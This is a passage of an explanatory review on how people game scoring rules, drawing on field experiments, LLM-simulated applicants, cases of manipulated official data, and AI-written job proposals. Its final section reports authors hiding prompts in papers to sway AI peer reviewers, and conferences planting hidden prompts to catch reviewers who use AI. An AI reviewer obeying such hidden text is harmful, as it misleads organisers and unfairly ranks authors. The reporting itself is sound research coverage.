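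The same choice also helps the rule that anticipates gaming. People who game easily have outcomes about 5 higher on average. Under this rule, gaming raises their predictions by about 4.1 and other people's by about 0.4, and this difference accounts for most of the gap in outcomes between the two groups. Much of the rule's accuracy therefore comes from gaming, which acts as a signal of the kind Spence described. The rule would lose this advantage if ease of gaming were unrelated to the outcome.

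In another simulation with two features, Björkegren and colleagues tested LASSO, a common method that simplifies a model by dropping its weaker features. It first dropped the feature that was hard to game, because that feature was the weaker predictor in data without gaming. Later, in a field experiment in Kenya, they measured how hard it actually was for people to game features.

### Language models as simulated applicants

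Researchers can simulate gaming by asking a language model what an applicant should do, instead of computing the response from a formula. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) did this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, using data on hiring, personal income, law school, loans and public assistance, with 1,000 simulated people in each setting. Each model received a person's features but not the scoring rule, and generated advice on how much effort to put into changing each feature. The simulated people followed this advice exactly. Xie and colleagues compared the results with a theoretical best response, calculated with effort costs they had set themselves.

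| Setting | Average rise in score, theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loans | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

The language models sometimes produced a larger rise than theory predicts. Xie and colleagues explain that the models had no access to the scoring rule and sometimes recommended more effort than the result was worth.

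Loans are the clear exception to the agreement. The lender's rule, a logistic regression, gave higher scores to people with more real-estate loans and, to a lesser extent, lower incomes. The theoretical agents therefore put most of their effort into taking out more of these loans. The language models gave more conventional advice, such as reducing debt and earning more, which barely raised the score. When Xie and colleagues used a neural network as the standard for who would really repay, GPT-5's advice raised the estimated chance of repayment by 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the theoretical response. A lender that assumed its applicants knew the rule would therefore prepare for the wrong changes if they were following a chatbot's advice.

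Averages also hide differences between individuals. In theory, everyone facing the same linear rule divides their effort in the same way. The language models gave different advice to different people and usually spread the effort more evenly. In hiring, for example, nearly all the effort should in theory go into computer skills, but GPT-5 recommended a mix of computer skills and education.

The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would ask for such advice or follow it. Language models are also uncertain stand-ins for people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews studies in which language models reproduced the overall pattern of human choices in games of trust, fairness and cooperation. But the results depended on the prompt and the sample, and some studies found the models more cooperative and altruistic than people. Simulated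 applicants with that bias might game a rule less than real ones would. The review also finds that more capable models behave more predictably. Of the three models Xie and colleagues tested, GPT-5 came closest to theory in three of five settings, which may mean that newer models are better at optimising without being more like real applicants.

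## Experiments with human participants

Simulated applicants do only what researchers program or prompt them to do. To measure how real people respond to a scoring rule, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, paid smartphone owners in Nairobi according to rules that scored how they used their phones. The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour, then compared an ordinary rule with one designed to account for gaming. Only some participants learned how their rule worked. In an October 2025 draft, the researchers said they knew of no earlier study that had deployed a rule accounting for gaming and tested it under real manipulation.

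### The app and the weekly rewards

Digital lenders in Kenya offer small loans through phone apps and score applicants on how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that collected the same kind of data and paid rewards instead. It recorded more than 1,000 features, including data on calls, texts, app use, battery level and location. The researchers planned for about 1,200 participants, according to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists describe their trials in advance. A larger budget allowed them to include 1,557, all adults who could travel to the Busara Center, a research laboratory in Nairobi.

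Participants received 100 shillings (about US$1) a week for uploading their data, plus a reward of up to 1,000 shillings. The maximum reward was 250 shillings until October 2019. The average payout under the disclosed rules in the last stage was between $3.50 and $4, not far below the typical digital loan of $4.80.

Each week, the app randomly assigned one of three kinds of rule:

- In control weeks, participants got a fixed payment and had no reason to change anything.
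- Single-behaviour rules paid a set amount for one action, such as 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening. The amount varied at random and was sometimes a deduction.
- Full rules, which came last, paid people according to a prediction about them, for example up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income.

Participants had to opt in each week before they saw their rule. Otherwise, those who found their rule hard to game might have skipped the week and been left out of the analysis, which covers only people who opted in and uploaded their data.

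For the full rules, the researchers also randomised whether a participant faced the standard or the gaming-aware rule, and whether the rule was hidden or disclosed. Participants facing a hidden rule knew only the characteristic and the maximum reward, while those facing a disclosed rule saw the formula in words and a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn. Focus groups had struggled with decimals, so the app offered "3 shillings for every 10 texts" rather than 0.3 shillings per text. Once participants had seen a disclosed rule for a characteristic, they never got a hidden rule for it.

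Every participant had an ideal payment for each characteristic. For a yes-or-no characteristic, such as scoring above the median on an intelligence test, the ideal payment was 1,000 shillings for participants who had it and nothing for the rest. The researchers measured a rule's error as the root mean squared difference between the payments it gave and the ideal payments.

### The model and the estimator

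The payment is α + β·x, where x lists a person's behaviours and β the weights on them. The person would behave as x̄ if no reward depended on it, and changing from x̄ to x costs

½(x − x̄)′C(x − x̄),

where C is a matrix of manipulation costs. The behaviour that maximises payment minus cost is

x* = x̄ + C⁻¹β.

If changing one behaviour doesn't make another easier or harder to change, behaviour k shifts by β_k/c_k. For texts sent, the estimated c_k is 0.035. A reward of 1 cent per text should therefore lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week. The extra texts earn 29 cents, half of which compensates for the effort of sending them.

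People also differ in how easily they game. If person i's costs are c_k/γ_i, gaming raises that person's payment by

γ_i · Σ β_k²/c_k.

As in Frankel and Kartik's model, gaming reduces accuracy only because the inflation it causes varies between people. This inflation depends on the squares of the weights, so halving every weight cuts it to a quarter.

The gaming-aware rule takes three steps to estimate:

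1. Average each person's behaviour over the control weeks to estimate x̄_i, after correcting for changes that affected everybody in a given week.
2. Use the randomly assigned single-behaviour rewards to estimate C and how much γ_i varies.
3. Choose α and β to minimise the average of (y_i − α − β·(x̄_i + C_i⁻¹β))², where y_i is the ideal payment and C_i is the person's own cost matrix.

An ordinary regression minimises the same expression without the term C_i⁻¹β. In the third step, the decision maker doesn't know how good each person is at gaming, so the method averages over random draws from the estimated distribution. The standard and gaming-aware rules both used a LASSO penalty and at most three features, partly so that people could read the formula on a small screen.

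The data were too noisy to show how paying people for one behaviour affects their other behaviours, so the researchers set those effects to zero, though some probably exist. For example, paying people for missed incoming calls also led them to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them.

Quadratic costs imply that behaviour changes in proportion to the reward. This was roughly true of participants, although they seemed to respond less to deductions than to payments. The evidence on deductions is limited because few participants faced them, but several of the full rules deducted money for texts.

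### How easily people changed each behaviour

The costs in the table come from the published article's online appendix. The last column applies the model's formula to a person of typical gaming ability.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Weekly increase for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
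| Calls with people outside the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who send a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | almost none |

By these estimates, texts sent respond 14 times as strongly as calls made. Texts received were almost as easy to increase as texts sent, probably because people who send more messages get more replies. Averages and measures of variability were generally much harder to change than simple counts.

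The individual estimates are imprecise. In a direct regression, the estimated effect of a 1-cent reward was 24.5 more texts sent, with a standard error of 16.1. None of the five main effects that Björkegren and colleagues highlight is statistically significant on its own, although a joint test clearly rejects the hypothesis that people ignored the rewards. The broad ranking of behaviours is therefore more trustworthy than any single estimate.

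Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming about 9% easier than others did. Observable traits like this left most of the variation unexplained. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

A lender may see each applicant only once, whereas this experiment observed people over many weeks. To imitate the lender's position, Björkegren and colleagues repeatedly drew a single rewarded week for each person and re-estimated the manipulation costs. The average costs over many draws were almost identical to those from the full data. But the estimated effect of technical skills varied so much between draws that even its direction was uncertain. One week per person may therefore be enough to rank behaviours by how costly they are to manipulate, but not to identify which people are better at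 manipulating them.

### What the two rules rewarded

For income, the standard rule gave most weight to calls made and texts sent. The gaming-aware rule mainly reduced its reliance on texts.

| Feature | Standard rule, cents per action | Gaming-aware rule, cents per action |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0 | −0.121 |

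When the standard income rule was hidden, participants made slightly fewer calls and sent slightly more texts than in control weeks, although the rule rewarded more calls and fewer texts. When the rule was disclosed, they made about 14 more calls and sent about 18 fewer texts, while the model predicts 1.3 more calls and 11 fewer texts. None of the observed changes is statistically significant, so they can't show whether the model predicts the size of the response correctly.

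Across all the full rules, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when the rules were hidden, and 75.4% did when they were disclosed. People evidently tried to look like the kind of person the app rewarded, but they often guessed wrong when they could not see the formula.

By the formula above, gaming the disclosed income rule would raise a typical person's payment by only about 5 cents under the standard weights and 1 cent under the gaming-aware ones. Yet the model predicted that disclosure would raise the standard rule's error from $3.57 to $3.70. For the error to rise that much, the gains from gaming must vary by nearly $1 between people, which is possible only if a few participants are many times better at gaming than the typical one. The gaming-aware rule therefore protects mainly against those few. When the researchers removed the unexplained variation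 between people from the model, its predictions of how well disclosed rules would perform were no more accurate than predictions that assumed nobody games.

### The cost of disclosure

The main results pool eight characteristics: income, intelligence, marital status, technical skills, phone activity, number of friends, and two counts of texts.

| Situation | Error of standard rule | Error of gaming-aware rule |
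|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody games | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Predicted by the model if disclosed | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual, hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual, disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the error of the standard rule by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). The disclosed gaming-aware rule had an error 9.3% higher than the hidden standard rule (standard error 4.2 points). The gaming-aware rule did 11% worse when disclosed than when hidden. These percentages come from the October 2025 draft, and the published appendix of August 2026 gives the same underlying errors.

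When the rules were disclosed, the gaming-aware rule had an error 11% lower than the standard rule, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily be due to chance, since it was based on only 164 weekly observations. When the rules were hidden, the two performed about equally well.

The size of the disclosure effect depends on how one measures it. The researchers had planned to report the mean squared error but took its square root to express it in dollars. Disclosure raised the standard rule's mean squared error by 51%, while disclosing and switching rules together raised the mean squared error by 19%. In a 2023 draft, Björkegren and colleagues had put the effect on the standard rule at 17%. The experiment ended in January 2020, so the later figure comes from a different analysis, not new participants.

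A robustness check in the appendix raises a more serious doubt. It leaves out participants who had earlier been rewarded for changing one of the behaviours in the rule, since their practice might affect the results. Under disclosure, the gaming-aware rule still has a lower error than the standard rule, $4.11 against $4.68. But the standard rule now has a higher error when hidden, at $5.12. That figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of $0.45, so the check doesn't show that disclosure helps. Still, the evidence for the gaming-aware rule is firmer than the evidence that disclosure worsens performance by 23%.

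The model also overestimated how much disclosure would hurt the standard rule, predicting that the error would roughly double when it rose by about a quarter. The cap of 1,000 shillings on each reward may partly explain this, because it limits what people can gain from extreme gaming. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method works by avoiding weights that encourage gaming, and that it may not need precise cost estimates to do so.

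### What the experiment leaves open

Phone data was a weak predictor of the characteristics a lender might care about. A regression on ten features explained 2.6% of the variation in income and 2.7% of the variation in whether people scored above the median on the intelligence test. For intelligence, giving everyone the same average payment would produce an error of at most $5.00, and the standard rule's expected error was $4.97 even without gaming. The experiment can therefore show how much noise gaming adds to payments, but it is weaker evidence of how much a lender with a useful credit score would lose.

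The researchers chose eight characteristics that they could predict relatively well and describe easily, and for which the standard and gaming-aware rules differed enough to compare. The registered plan didn't include the last criterion. The researchers acknowledge that it favours rules that are sensitive to gaming, so both the loss from disclosure and the benefit of the new method could be smaller elsewhere.

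The experiment involved no actual loans. Rewards rose steadily with the score up to a cap, whereas most theory in this field concerns a threshold for acceptance. The experiment also measured only gaming, not improvement, since sending fewer texts for a week doesn't raise anyone's income.

Each rule lasted only a week, so people had little chance to work out a hidden one. The small difference between weeks with hidden rules and control weeks therefore shows that secrecy can work briefly, but a long-running lender shouldn't expect the same protection.

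A power cut and an app fault prevented many participants from uploading data in the first two weeks of the study's final stage, and the researchers discarded a later week because the server had failed. They found afterwards that their cost estimates hadn't been the best fit to the data, and that they had entered the variation in gaming ability incorrectly in most of the rules. Under their final model, the median gaming-aware rule still delivered 90% of the improvement that a correctly calculated one would have. These errors would if anything have weakened the gaming-aware rule, so they don't explain its advantage.

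### Cheaper ways to allow for gaming

A decision maker might ask people how easy each behaviour is to change instead of running months of experiments. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how a typical Kenyan smartphone owner would respond to various rewards. The costs of changing behaviour implied by these predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs.

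The respondents saw that texts were easier to increase than calls but greatly underestimated the difference. Their answers implied that increasing calls was 1.4 times as costly as increasing texts, compared with 14 times in the experiment. Across seven behaviours that appeared in the income and intelligence rules, the survey costs differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the measured costs by a factor of about 100. The calculation may exaggerate their error, because a respondent who predicted no change implied an extremely high cost, and a few such answers can dominate an average.

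Even these rough costs could be useful. The table shows the errors that the experimental model predicts for disclosed rules trained in three ways.

| Characteristic | Standard rule | Rule using survey costs | Rule using measured costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $3.88 | $3.64 | $3.59 |
| Intelligence | $4.99 | $4.99 | $4.98 |

For income, the survey-based rule achieves about four-fifths of the predicted improvement. For intelligence, there was hardly any improvement to be made. The researchers didn't try the survey-based rules on participants, so these figures depend on the accuracy of the model, which overestimated how badly standard rules would do.

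Another simple approach is to drop the features that are easiest to game and train an ordinary rule on the rest. Under the same model, this makes rules harder to game but can make them less accurate, because it discards useful information. In extreme cases, LASSO keeps none of the remaining features because none predicts well enough. The gaming-aware rule could instead keep a feature such as the number of texts sent, but give it a lower weight.

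Björkegren and colleagues also used the measured costs to simulate repeated retraining. After about four rounds, the retrained rule was nearly as good as the gaming-aware one. Further retraining made it slightly worse for income and considerably worse for intelligence, where the error eventually exceeded the original rule's. The swings were milder than in their earlier Monte Carlo study, but a decision maker would still need to know when to stop retraining.

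### When people misjudge the weights

Participants in Kenya who saw a rule also got a calculator that showed the effect of every change. Most people who face a scoring rule have no such help and may misunderstand the rule even when told which features count. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, model people who misjudge a rule's feature weights and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. Their user studies support the idea that people respond to algorithms with such biases.

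Suppose a score gives coursework a weight of 0.8 and an interview a weight of 0.2. An applicant is one point short of acceptance, and acceptance is worth 2 to her. Her effort equals the sum of the squares of her changes to the two features, and she chooses the changes that she thinks will gain the point with the least effort.

| Weights she believes in | Cost of her effort | Actual rise in score | Result | Net gain |
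|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (correct) | 1.47 | 1.00 | accepted | 0.53 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.90 | rejected | −1.22 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.92 | 1.08 | accepted | 0.08 |

An applicant who overestimates the importance of coursework neglects the interview and just misses acceptance. One who underestimates it gets in but spends about 30% more than necessary. If acceptance were worth only 1.7, she would wrongly conclude that it wasn't worth trying. If the rule is fixed, an applicant can never gain by misjudging the weights.

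The effect on the decision maker depends on who makes the mistake. If an unqualified applicant tries to game the classifier and fails, the decision maker avoids wrongly accepting her. If a qualified applicant needs the extra point only because the decision maker has raised its threshold, and she fails to get it, the decision maker wrongly rejects her. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh likewise conclude that biased applicants can leave a firm better or worse off than fully rational ones would.

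If unqualified people game badly, a decision maker who accounts for this can set a lower threshold, as in the noisy-response model, so qualified applicants may still gain as a group.

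## Gaming observed in deployed scoring systems

The researchers in Kenya knew how people used their phones when no reward depended on it. Researchers who study a system already in use rarely have such a baseline, so they have to reconstruct what the data would have looked like without gaming. They look mainly for three signs:

- Bunching at a threshold. Exam marks and incomes usually vary smoothly across a large population, so a gap just below a pass mark and a pile-up just above it suggest that somebody moved cases across.
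- A sudden break in time, for instance when officials learn a formula or lose control of the measurements.
- A mismatch with a measure that nobody had a reason to distort, such as a household survey or a satellite reading.

Bunching shows only changes made near the threshold, a sudden change over time may coincide with some other event, and an independent measure is often less precise. The most convincing studies therefore combine several of these signs.

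The best-documented cases involve rules rather than models learned from data: a fixed formula in Colombia, a pass mark in New York, pollution targets in China and a sales ban in Chile. In Chile, the fish vendors under inspection gamed the ban themselves, but in the other three cases officials or teachers changed the data.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia began using a poverty score called SISBEN to decide who could receive subsidised health insurance. Interviewers went door to door asking about housing, utilities, education and family members, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that when local officials received the formula, a sharp break emerged in the distribution of scores exactly at the threshold.

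In a 2010 draft, Camacho and Conover examined records on about 18 million people. Colombia's central government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet sometime after July 1997. The distribution of scores had no clear break at 47 before then, but one appeared in 1998 and grew until 2003. A recession in 1999 could have made more families poor, but it would not have concentrated their scores just below 47. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which didn't determine anybody's benefits, showed no such break.

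The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so cheaters must usually have falsified the answers. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose families' answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% had scores below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 household survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and gave them all a score of 31. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person handled all of the interviews. Individual lies can't explain this pattern, though some families reportedly hid possessions or borrowed children.

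The likely motive was to win votes. The break at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before an election. Before mayors knew the formula, municipalities conducted more interviews in the run-up to elections, because many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify.

Camacho and Conover roughly estimated that three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. In 2003, the government introduced a new questionnaire and kept the new formula secret, but Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found individuals manipulating the second version too.

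A stricter threshold would have helped little, because an official who makes up the answers can produce a score of 31 as easily as one of 46. In the college example, by contrast, each extra point takes more effort.

### Teachers who graded their own students

High school students in New York have to pass Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate. For years, teachers at the students' own schools graded these exams. The cutoff was 55 or 65 out of 100, depending on the diploma. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied 1.6 million exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010.

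Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each score, leaving out the scores closest to the cutoffs, to estimate how many exams would have received those scores if teachers had graded impartially. The number of exams missing just below each cutoff was similar to the surplus at or just above it, as it should be if teachers had moved exams from one side to the other. The researchers estimated that teachers had inflated about 44% of the scores close enough to a cutoff to be worth changing, or about 6% of all exams.

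Andrews (2016) reports that students were five times as likely to get a 65 as a 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. Such ratios can be large even if teachers leave many failing scores alone, because teachers raise several different scores to the same one. Suppose 1% of students earn each score from 60 to 65, and teachers raise half of those below 65 to exactly 65. Then 0.5% of students have a 64 and 3.5% have a 65, a ratio of seven to one.

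Students couldn't have aimed for these scores, because only the graders had the chart that converted raw points into final scores. Schools had to grade maths and science exams a second time if the score was between 60 and 64, which gave teachers an opportunity to find another point. The timing also suggests that teachers were responsible. Manipulation fell by about 80% when the state ended this regrading in 2011, and it disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading at central locations.

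Dee and colleagues argue that many teachers inflated scores to help their students, having found that school ratings and performance pay didn't explain the manipulation. By comparing students before and after the reforms, they estimated that an inflated score made a student 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but 10 points less likely to take the courses and exams needed for an advanced diploma. A student who passes undeservedly moves on without relearning the basics, which failing would have required. Most models of strategic classification assume that acceptance has no downside for the person accepted, but it did for some of these students.

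### Pollution readings before and after automation

China's central government judged local officials partly on air quality, but the same officials collected the readings. It then introduced a system that sent readings from monitoring stations to the central government in real time. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found that reported levels of PM10, a measure of small airborne particles, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

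An earlier version of the study by Greenstone and colleagues, covering 654 stations in 123 cities, puts the jump at 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation. Officials had therefore left out about a third of the pollution, and reported levels rose by more than 50%.

The stations kept the same PM10 equipment, and satellite measurements of haze didn't jump when the cities switched. The satellite data are monthly and only roughly reflect pollution at ground level, but they make a sudden real increase in pollution unlikely. Some of the rise may have an innocent explanation, because the new system required at least 20 hours of readings for a daily figure instead of 12, but leaving out the most polluted hours was also one way officials could cheat.

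Earlier researchers had found bunching in Chinese pollution data around an index value of 100, then an important threshold, but couldn't tell from this whether officials also altered readings far from it. The jump in the average suggests that underreporting was much more general. Greenstone and colleagues made separate estimates for 74 cities and found statistically significant underreporting in 33, with jumps of more than 75 micrograms in 12. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to underreport more.

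Residents had relied on these figures too. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after automation, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves too little. The government also publicised the dangers of air pollution at the time, so more accurate readings may not be the only reason for the increase.

### Fish vendors and their inspectors

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it reproduces. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, ran a randomised trial with the government to see how vendors responded to inspections. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and faced a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers measured illegal sales by sending undercover shoppers to ask for hake, a measure vendors had no reason to game. In some places, the government also ran a campaign to tell consumers about the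 ban.

| Measure taken | Fall in stalls openly selling fresh hake | Fall in stalls selling any hake |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 17.8 percentage points | 13.0 percentage points |
| Information campaign | 13.3 percentage points | 13.1 percentage points |
| Both | 17.9 percentage points | 13.9 percentage points |

These falls are relative to markets with neither measure, and none of those in the last column is statistically significant at the 5% level. Inspections look more effective than the campaign if one counts only fish on display, but not if one includes fish that vendors hid or claimed to have frozen before the ban. Vendors used both tricks where inspectors visited and neither where there was only a campaign. An evaluation based on what inspectors could see would have exaggerated the success of the inspections.

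Vendors also learned to evade inspections. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas were hiding it or calling it frozen. Predictable inspections reduced sales by only 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for unpredictable ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.036). Frequent inspections reduced sales by 7 points and less frequent ones by 16. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that vendors learned the inspectors' weaknesses sooner when visits were frequent, which fits the rise in hiding and mislabeling over the month. But the difference between frequent and less frequent inspections could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), so it's weak evidence for inspecting less.

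### Where the models fit these cases

Colombia's experience supports the basic assumption that people game a rule more precisely once they know it. Officials had a reason to favour voters from the start, but the break at 47 appeared only once they had the formula. The breaks were larger before close elections, which also suggests that officials responded to what they stood to gain.

The pile-ups in Colombia and New York resemble the one that exact best response produces at the college's threshold. American credit scores had no such pile-up at lenders' usual cut-off. One reason may be that officials and teachers controlled the records and knew the formula, while borrowers can only guess how paying off a card will change their scores. Exact best response may therefore describe insiders better than ordinary applicants.

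The models' assumption that each agent decides only about their own features fits less well. A supervisor who approves 45,000 false interviews makes one decision for all of them, and the families may not know. The Colombian government would have learned little about this risk by estimating how much effort it takes a family to look poor.

Most models also treat manipulation costs as fixed. The fish vendors in Chile found cheaper ways to evade inspectors within weeks, so costs measured in early September would soon have been wrong. In the audit models, the decision maker chooses the probability of detection, but in the fish markets it also depended on how well vendors had learned to hide.

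New York and China reduced gaming by no longer letting people with a stake in the results take the measurements. In terms of the models, they made manipulation harder instead of adjusting the rule to account for it. This is more difficult to do when applicants write the material themselves and software can write it for them.

### What AI did to cover letters

Freelancer.com is an online marketplace where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs there before and after language models came into wide use. They had a language model grade how closely each proposal addressed the job, mainly by looking for signs that the worker had read the posting and written something specific to it.

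Before language models, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $25.67 less. After March 2024, it was worth $14.85. This 42% fall understates the change because scores also became more spread out, so one standard deviation now covers more points. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the value of each extra point on their scale fell by about 64%, from roughly $9.20 to $3.30.

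Before workers could write proposals with AI, employers had good reason to care about tailored ones. Workers who spent more time on a proposal usually tailored it more, and they were more likely to complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took more time tended to be less tailored. Tailoring also stopped predicting which of the hired workers would do the job well.

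*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looked more closely at the arrival of that tool in April 2023, using more than five million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so the study compared workers with and without access. Using it made letters more tailored by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had written the least tailored letters gained the most, which reduced the differences between good and bad writers.

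The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which were which. A worker who still wrote careful letters by hand therefore lost much of the benefit. GPT-4 had come out a month before the tool, so the tool may not account for the whole decline. Employers also began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past jobs on the platform. The correlation between these scores and replies rose by 22%. This change makes sense for employers, but new workers may find it harder to get started.

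The effect on who gets hired is less certain. Galdin and Silbert used data from before language models to simulate a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures assume a complete loss of the signal, while in the real data it only became weaker. Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of people hired or in their pay during the first five months. This is consistent with the simulation, in which overall hiring fell by only 1.5%, because the total can stay almost the same while different people get the jobs.

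### When gaming costs almost nothing

The original college example shows why a rule can stay accurate when gaming first becomes easier, then lose its accuracy as gaming becomes easier still. Suppose the highest possible score is 1, the college always chooses the most accurate threshold, and software makes scores easier to raise without making anyone a better student.

| Cost per unit of score | Most an applicant would raise it | Best threshold | Share misjudged | Average cost of acceptance for qualified applicants |
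|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | none | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | none | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | none | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 30% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | no practical limit | none works | 50% | depends on the threshold |

Until the cost of each point falls to 2, the college can maintain perfect accuracy by raising its threshold, but qualified applicants pay more in total even though each point costs less. Below 2, the college would need a threshold above the maximum score. An organisation that monitors only its accuracy might therefore notice no problem until shortly before its rule fails.

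Spence's model leads to a similar conclusion. If education became ten times cheaper for everyone in his example, employers could still separate the two groups by setting the requirement between 10 and 20 units instead of between 1 and 2. But a cover letter that already answers every point in the job posting can't be made ten times more tailored. And if AI also makes tailoring equally easy for strong and weak applicants, no standard will separate them.

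A decision maker can then give the feature less weight and look for others that AI can't easily change. Employers on Freelancer.com did this by turning to reputation scores. The loss is greatest where no good substitute exists. Galdin and Silbert estimated that a worker's visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in the ability that proposals had revealed.

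### Hidden text aimed at AI reviewers

Some researchers have tried to influence AI reviewers, which are learned models, by hiding text in their own papers that human readers would not notice. In July 2025, The Japan Times reported that the newspaper Nikkei had found such text in 17 papers from 14 universities in eight countries, mostly in computer science. *Nature* then found 18 papers in its own search, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The two lists may overlap. Both cover only publicly posted papers, so they don't show how common the practice is among papers submitted for review.

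These counts also don't show whether any of the papers benefited. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that hidden text can change AI reviews in controlled tests, but that some models are much more resistant than others. It also describes a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised the scores from AI reviewers by 0.45 points on average. Polishing a paper for an AI reviewer is closer to the cover letter problem and harder to police, because conferences can forbid hidden text and search for it but can hardly forbid authors to improve their writing.

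The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared in 2025 that hiding text to obtain a favourable AI review is scientific misconduct (quoted in Willison, 2025). This applied even though ICML had forbidden reviewers to use language models for their reviews. The organisers compared the practice to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one, but they accepted hidden text as a way to detect reviewers who use AI.

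The following year, ICML used that method itself. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers connected with them had broken the rules on AI. The 506 reviewers involved were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered. They resemble the workers in the models of training data who save effort when nobody can observe it. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they judged only whether reviewers had kept to a policy they had agreed to, not the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

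The penalty was severe, and enforcing it caused problems for others. The conference removed the offending reviews, so some papers needed new reviewers at short notice. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also put hidden text in papers in 2026 to catch reviewers who used AI. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that the method was effective, but some researchers thought it eroded trust between reviewers and organisers.
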